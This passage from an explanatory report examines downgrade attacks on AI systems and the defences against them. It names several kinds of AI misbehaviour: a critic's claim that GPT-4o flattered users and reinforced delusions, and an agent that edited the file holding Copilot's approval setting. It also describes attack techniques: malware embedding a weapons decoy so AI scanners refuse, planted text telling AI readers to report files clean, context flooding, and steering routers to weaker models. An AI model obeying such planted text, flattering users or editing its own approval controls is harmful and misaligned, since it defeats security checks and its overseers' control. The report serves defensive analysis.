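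The security company ESET found an example in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, used in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script contained a decoy request about building a nuclear weapon, a technique ESET named GuardBreaker. The script was meant to install MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses and that brings in further malware. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety*, the group usually attacks the transport and energy sectors and has passed targets on to Sandworm, a unit linked to Russian military intelligence.

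ESET reports an attempt but gives no evidence that the target had an AI scanner, that any scanner refused to read the script, or that the attack went further as a result. It infers from the decoy that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system. This is plausible, because the group's recent attacks also looked for ordinary analysis tools on the victim's computer.

Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) described an earlier case, from June, in which spyware opened with text about nuclear and biological weapons, along with fake instructions for an AI system. ESET credits the security company Socket with a very similar find in malicious packages for Python programmers, so the two are probably the same case.

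ESET also summarises two variations. In the same campaign, the company StepSecurity found text telling any AI model that read the file to report it as clean. In a separate incident, a package repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that a model would hit its limit on how much text it can consider at once before reaching the malicious part. As with GuardBreaker, the reports describe the attackers' apparent aims but not their results.

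A malware author can add a comment with almost no effort, so the technique's appearance in several places is weak evidence that it works. It may even backfire, because the text is in plain view and legitimate software very rarely contains a request for help with a nuclear weapon. A scanner's owner could reasonably treat the refusal as a reason for suspicion.

### When silence counts as a pass

A refusal of this kind is safe in that the model gives nobody any help with weapons. Language models can't reliably separate instructions from data, so the model may fail to identify the request as part of a file it is supposed to examine. Its developer probably prefers too many refusals to too few.

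The scanner's owner has a different problem because the file was never checked. If the model declines to give a verdict out of caution, and the owner's software treats a missing verdict as a clean one, the malware gets through.

ESET advises companies to find out exactly what an AI tool inspects, where it fits in the decision process, and what happens when it refuses or can't finish. It argues that no model should have sole authority to declare code safe, and that a lack of output should trigger further checks. ESET sells security services, including some it recommends in the same article, so it has an interest in companies buying several layers of protection. Its advice about missing output is still sound, and to follow it, a company may only need to change a rule in software it already has.

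However, someone has to look at the held files, and an attacker could send a lot of them to keep the analysts busy. Holding the files is still much better than accepting them unread.

### Downgrade attack or denial of service

Whether a forced failure counts as a downgrade attack depends mostly on what the system does next.

| Situation | What happens next | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| A filter has an outage and the service continues | Unfiltered answers | A weak mode, but no attack unless someone causes the outage |
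| Someone makes a check fail and the service stops | No answers | Denial of service |
| A scanner refuses a file and the owner's software accepts it | Unread malware gets in | Downgrade attack |
| A scanner refuses a file and the owner's software holds it | Delay | Denial of service at most |
| A scanner obeys planted text and reports a file as clean | A wrong verdict | Prompt injection |

A scanner meets all five conditions for a working downgrade if its owner lets through files that the AI refused to check. Files can still pass without an AI check, and the author of a file can cause this by what they put in it. Nothing verifies why the verdict is missing. The owner is unlikely to notice, because the file looks like any other that passed, and the weaker mode removes the check that the attacker needs to avoid. This describes a badly configured scanner, and nobody has publicly shown it happening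 to a real company.

Text that tells the scanner to report a file as clean is a different kind of attack, because the check runs but gives the wrong answer. The package with the endlessly repeated phrase is an intermediate case. If a scanner reads only the beginning of a file and the scanner's owner treats that as a complete check, the effect is much the same as accepting a refusal.

Azure's filter meets the first condition, since the unfiltered mode exists, and the fifth, at least for content that the model wouldn't refuse by itself. The second is uncertain, because Microsoft describes outages and delays, not attacks, and Zhou and colleagues studied guardrails for agents rather than this filter. The third is harder to apply, because the service's response includes an accurate notice that no filtering was done. The fourth depends on each developer, since users won't know that the filter didn't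 run if the application ignores this notice.

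## Which remedies carry over to AI systems

An AI company can withdraw an old model much faster than the phone industry withdrew the A5/2 cipher, because the model runs on the company's own computers, whereas A5/2 was built into millions of handsets. The main repair in TLS, signing the negotiation, is much harder to apply to AI systems, because a router chooses a model by reading text that anyone may have written.

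### Retiring old models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all announce when they will retire models. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models in *Model deprecations*. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most models and three for specialised versions, unless safety or compliance concerns require less. Google's notice periods vary more. Releasebot, a site that collects software companies' release notes, lists Google's latest announcements in *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

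| Company | Notice | Recent and upcoming retirements | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for most models | GPT-5 and o3 on December 11, 2026; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027 | They fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026; Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027 | They fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | Two weeks to a month in these cases | Gemini 2.5 Pro on December 1, 2026; Gemini 4 Argon on December 15, 2026 | A different Gemini model answers |

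OpenAI gave three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would end on October 14, 2026, half the minimum notice it now states for most models.

These models have short lifetimes compared with encryption protocols. SSL 3.0 was nearly 18 years old when the POODLE attack exploited it. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and guarantees it only until June 9, 2027. Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available in October 2026 and will replace it two months later.

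Unlike the other two, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash since December 1, charging Flash's price. This keeps some applications running, though Google warns that others will need changes to work with the new model. A developer who asks for one model by name can therefore get answers from another. Returning an error would be more disruptive, but developers would be less likely to overlook the change. On Google's cloud platform, however, a request for a retired model typically returned an error as of March 2026, according to the company.

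Retiring a model may not remove it everywhere it runs. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude, sets its own retirement dates, so a model retired from Anthropic's API may still be available there. OpenAI sometimes lets a developer arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. This exception is probably harmless to other customers, since an attacker can't force them onto a model that only one customer can reach.

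### Why people want old models kept

OpenAI (2026) said it brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT in 2025 partly because some subscribers wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a newer model. By January 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, according to a company statement quoted in Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). With hundreds of millions of users, that could be several hundred thousand people.

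Some users campaigned to keep GPT-4o. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that one critic saw the campaign itself as evidence of a problem. He argued that training had made GPT-4o prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, and so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. If he was right, the model may have harmed some of the people most eager to keep it.

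GPT-4o's low use doesn't show how many people the old model exposed to downgrade attacks. ChatGPT users picked it from a menu, and no public report describes an outsider making that choice for them. Removing it from the menu therefore probably did little to protect legitimate users from these attacks, though it may have made misuse slightly less convenient.

Businesses object for more practical reasons. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, one person asks how to reproduce Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance with newer models, and writes that founders, teams and copywriters rely on it. In September 2026, Google had restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users and said it would keep the models available until further notice. This was a sensible intermediate step, because it stopped new customers from becoming dependent on an old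 model without breaking the applications that existing customers had tested. About six weeks after that reassurance, Google gave a month's notice that it would retire Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is less helpful to a company that has to test everything again.

Retiring a model can hinder research even when a replacement is available. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement cuts researchers off from models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. This affects safety research too. The UK AI Security Institute could measure how much harder jailbreaking had become only because it could test an older model alongside a newer one.

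Safety fallbacks give providers another reason to keep old models. Opus 4.8 answers cybersecurity requests that the classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 flag, and Anthropic will not retire it before May 28, 2027. Before retiring Opus 4.8, Anthropic will need another fallback that is less capable than the model it stands in for but still well protected.

Anthropic also lists risks to "model welfare", the idea that a model might have interests that deserve moral consideration. It has committed to preserving the weights of its models, the numbers that a model learns in training, and hopes to make past models available again someday. Before retiring Claude Sonnet 3.6, Anthropic interviewed the model about its retirement. Its answers were mostly neutral, but it asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models, and Anthropic acted on both requests.

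A company can remove a model from a service and still preserve its weights. An attacker cannot force a downgrade to a model that exists only in storage, because no request can reach it. If Anthropic reopens access to old models, it could do so through a separate service for researchers, so that no ordinary customer's request can reach them.

### Published weights stay available

A company that has published a model's weights can stop hosting the model, but it can't delete the copies other people have downloaded. Many independent companies may be running it by then. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 ordinary services offering the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B and nine offering Gemma-4-31B, all through OpenRouter.

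This resembles what happened after A5/2 was banned from new phones, when old handsets that supported it kept working. The problem may last longer with AI models, because handsets wear out while model files can be copied indefinitely. The developer's retirement notice has little effect, and each hosting service has to decide for itself when to drop the model.

A service can still protect its users by removing the old model from the options available to its router or fallback. Copies elsewhere help people who want to misuse the model, but an attacker can't use them to force the model on customers of a service that no longer runs it.

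### Choosing the model in advance

Signing a request doesn't protect a router, because the signature would also cover any text planted in the request. A filter such as RerouteGuard, from Zhang and colleagues, can catch some of that text, but keeping untrusted text out of the routing decision is more reliable.

The simplest way to do this is version pinning, in which a developer names an exact version of a model and sends every request to it. For example, OpenAI offers two versions of GPT-4o, dated August and November 2024. A general name can be less stable. Google's name for its latest Flash model pointed to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash by late May.

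Pinning prevents planted text from changing which model answers, because there is no router to influence. But the developer then has to pay for a strong model on easy questions or accept a cheap one on hard questions. The developer also misses safety improvements in later versions. If many customers pin old versions, the provider has more reason to keep them running, which can prolong the risk from outdated models.

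Pinning also requires the provider to keep serving the named model. When Google redirects requests from a retired model, a different model answers under the name in the developer's code. A developer who would prefer an error to a silent switch can check the retirement schedule regularly. OpenAI makes this easier by including shutdown dates in the model information that software can retrieve automatically, and Anthropic lets customers export a record of which models their applications have used.

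A developer who needs several models can still choose between them without reading the user's text. A clinic's software could send every symptom question to a strong model and every appointment reminder to a cheap one, based on which part of the program made the request. Text planted in a patient's message would then not affect the choice. The clinic would save less than with a router, which could also send easy symptom questions to the cheap model. This approach works only if the attacker cannot change the information used to choose the model. Copilot's approval setting, for example, failed in August 2025 because the agent could edit the file that contained it.

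Another compromise is to let untrusted text move a request to a better-protected model but never to a less protected one. An attacker could still raise costs, as Shafran and colleagues showed in experiments, but couldn't weaken the protection. The operator must know which model is better protected, and the model that better resists misuse may not be the one that better resists hijacking.

Anthropic's API has a more limited version of this control for fallbacks. When developers name their own fallback models, each one must be on Anthropic's list of permitted fallbacks for the requested model. A document that sets off a classifier can still cause a switch, but it can't add a model to the list, so developers know in advance which models might answer and can test them all.

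### Checking which model answered

If the provider labels each response with a model's name, as Claude's API does, the developer's software can compare that name with the model it requested and discard the response if they don't match. This helps against an outside attacker, but a dishonest service could use a cheap model and label the response with the name of an expensive one.

Some services appear to mislead their customers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) (a different team from RerouteGuard's) studied unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. They found 17 of these resellers in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested three popular ones in depth, covering 24 combinations of reseller and model. In 11 of the 24, the answers failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models.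 Another three differed substantially from the official models.

On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. Measured harmfulness was sometimes lower than the official figure and sometimes higher, reaching nearly twice that figure.

These results cover only three resellers, chosen partly for their popularity, so they are weak evidence about established providers. Zhang and colleagues also note that a fingerprint match is evidence of which model ran but not proof, and that a service that passes today may later change its model.

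### What tests of the answers can detect

The easiest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that the answer often reveals the model's family or developer, but not details such as its size. A provider can also instruct the model to claim a different identity.

Software that identifies models by their writing style is more accurate when the models are very different. In earlier research that Cai and colleagues cite, it was about 98% accurate at telling unrelated models apart and about 80% accurate for larger and smaller models in the same series. When Cai and colleagues tried to tell full models from quantised versions, which store the same weights less precisely to save memory, accuracy was around 50%, no better than guessing.

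A dishonest provider can also adapt by using the real model for questions that look like a test and a cheaper one for everything else, or by mixing the two at random. Cai and colleagues found that log probabilities, the likelihoods that a model assigns to each piece of text it writes, give stronger evidence than text alone, but not every provider discloses them. As of March 2025, OpenAI's API could return them for the 20 most likely options at each step, while Anthropic's returned none.

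API-TAIL, published in October 2026, needs only the text of the answers. The tester downloads the model that the service claims to use and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. In simplified form, the score is

z = (surprise of the answer − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

Honest services run the same model with different settings, such as temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. These settings tend to shift all the scores together, so Mei and colleagues first adjust for the temperature that best fits the whole batch. They then count the answers that still score above 3 and flag the service if there are too many. In one test, the limit was seven out of 200.

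They tested the method by replacing a tenth of the answers with answers from another model:

| Claimed model and substitute | Detected after 200 requests | Detected after 400 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (short answers) | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, replaced by a related Gemma model (short answers) | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by its previous release from an outside host (short answers) | 33% | 62% |
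| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by its previous release from the developer's platform (long answers) | 0% | 0% |

A test of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. The highest false-alarm rate among the 26 ordinary services was 6.9%, which would mean three or four false alarms a year if that service were tested weekly. The method also usually flagged one service that openly adds its own instructions to customers' requests, although nothing suggests that the service used the wrong model.

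The last two rows of the table matter most for detecting downgrades, because a legacy model is often the previous release of the model a user requested. This substitution was the hardest to detect with the method, and sometimes couldn't be detected at all.

The method also can't check Claude or GPT-6 from outside, because the tester needs a copy of the weights. It relies on a pattern across many answers, so it will miss an attacker who downgrades a single important request. The test may also pass if the tester's own requests all go to the right model while another customer's go to the wrong one. Such audits are better suited to catching a provider that downgrades a large share of its traffic to save money. Even then, the provider could fool the audit, since Mei and colleagues cite research showing that services can imitate another model's fingerprint.

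### Proof from the hardware

Hardware attestation could provide stronger evidence of which model is running. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that isolates a program even from the computer's owner. The hardware can sign a statement identifying the software it has loaded. If the provider sets up the statement to identify the model's weights too, a customer can compare it with a published fingerprint of the right model without the provider revealing the weights.

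Cai and colleagues consider attestation a promising way to prove which model is running, and less demanding than zero-knowledge proofs. Zero-knowledge proofs show mathematically that a computation was correct and can also keep the weights secret, but they require a great deal of extra computing for large models. The main obstacles to attestation are that it needs suitable hardware and that the provider has to adopt it, which companies have less reason to do if they have something to hide.

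Attestation is the closest AI counterpart to the signature in TLS 1.3, but the signature protects the negotiation, while attestation only identifies the model that ran. If planted text steers a router to a weaker model, the hardware will correctly attest that the weaker model ran. The customer's software then has to compare that model with the one that should have run and reject the answer if they differ, much as a browser ends the connection when it finds the TLS 1.3 downgrade marker. Attestation also can't show that the model is safe, or that a filter outside the protected environment checked the request.

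### The same protection for every model

An operator can also leave the choice of model open to influence but make sure that every model that might answer resists attacks about equally well. Forcing a switch can then still lower the quality of the answer, but it doesn't make the system easier to misuse or hijack. In the router experiments, steering increased harmful answers mainly because Mixtral refused far fewer harmful requests than GPT-4o.

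Providers don't necessarily aim to protect every model equally. Anthropic, for example, sets safeguards separately for each model and type of risk, according to what the model can do. This is reasonable for misuse but makes less sense for hijacking, because even a model with little capability can be hijacked. The weakest model with access to an inbox needs at least as much protection from planted text as the strongest.

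Protections outside the model are the easiest to equalise, because an operator can apply the same sandbox, approval rules for actions and scan for planted text to every model that can answer. OpenAI's safety routing for legacy models in its business plans is a partial example. However, a scan that adds little to the price of an expensive answer may add a large percentage to the price of a cheap one. Sharing one filter also means that a single failure can expose every model at once, especially if the service lets requests through unchecked when it fails.

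Each model still needs its own tests, because models behind the same outer protection can have different weaknesses. OpenAI recommends that developers run typical requests through both the current model and its replacement before switching, and compare answers, speed and cost. A developer concerned about downgrades should also compare how often each model refuses harmful requests and how often it follows planted instructions. Developers who name their own fallbacks for Claude have to do this testing themselves, and repeat it when a model is retired.

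The switch itself also needs testing, because a fallback model may take over partway through a task. If a classifier on the Claude API stops a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the text so far but doesn't get the first model's reasoning. If the answer isn't streamed, the fallback model starts again without the partial text. An agent may therefore lose track of why the first model chose a particular step, and a test that starts a new conversation with the fallback model won't reveal this.
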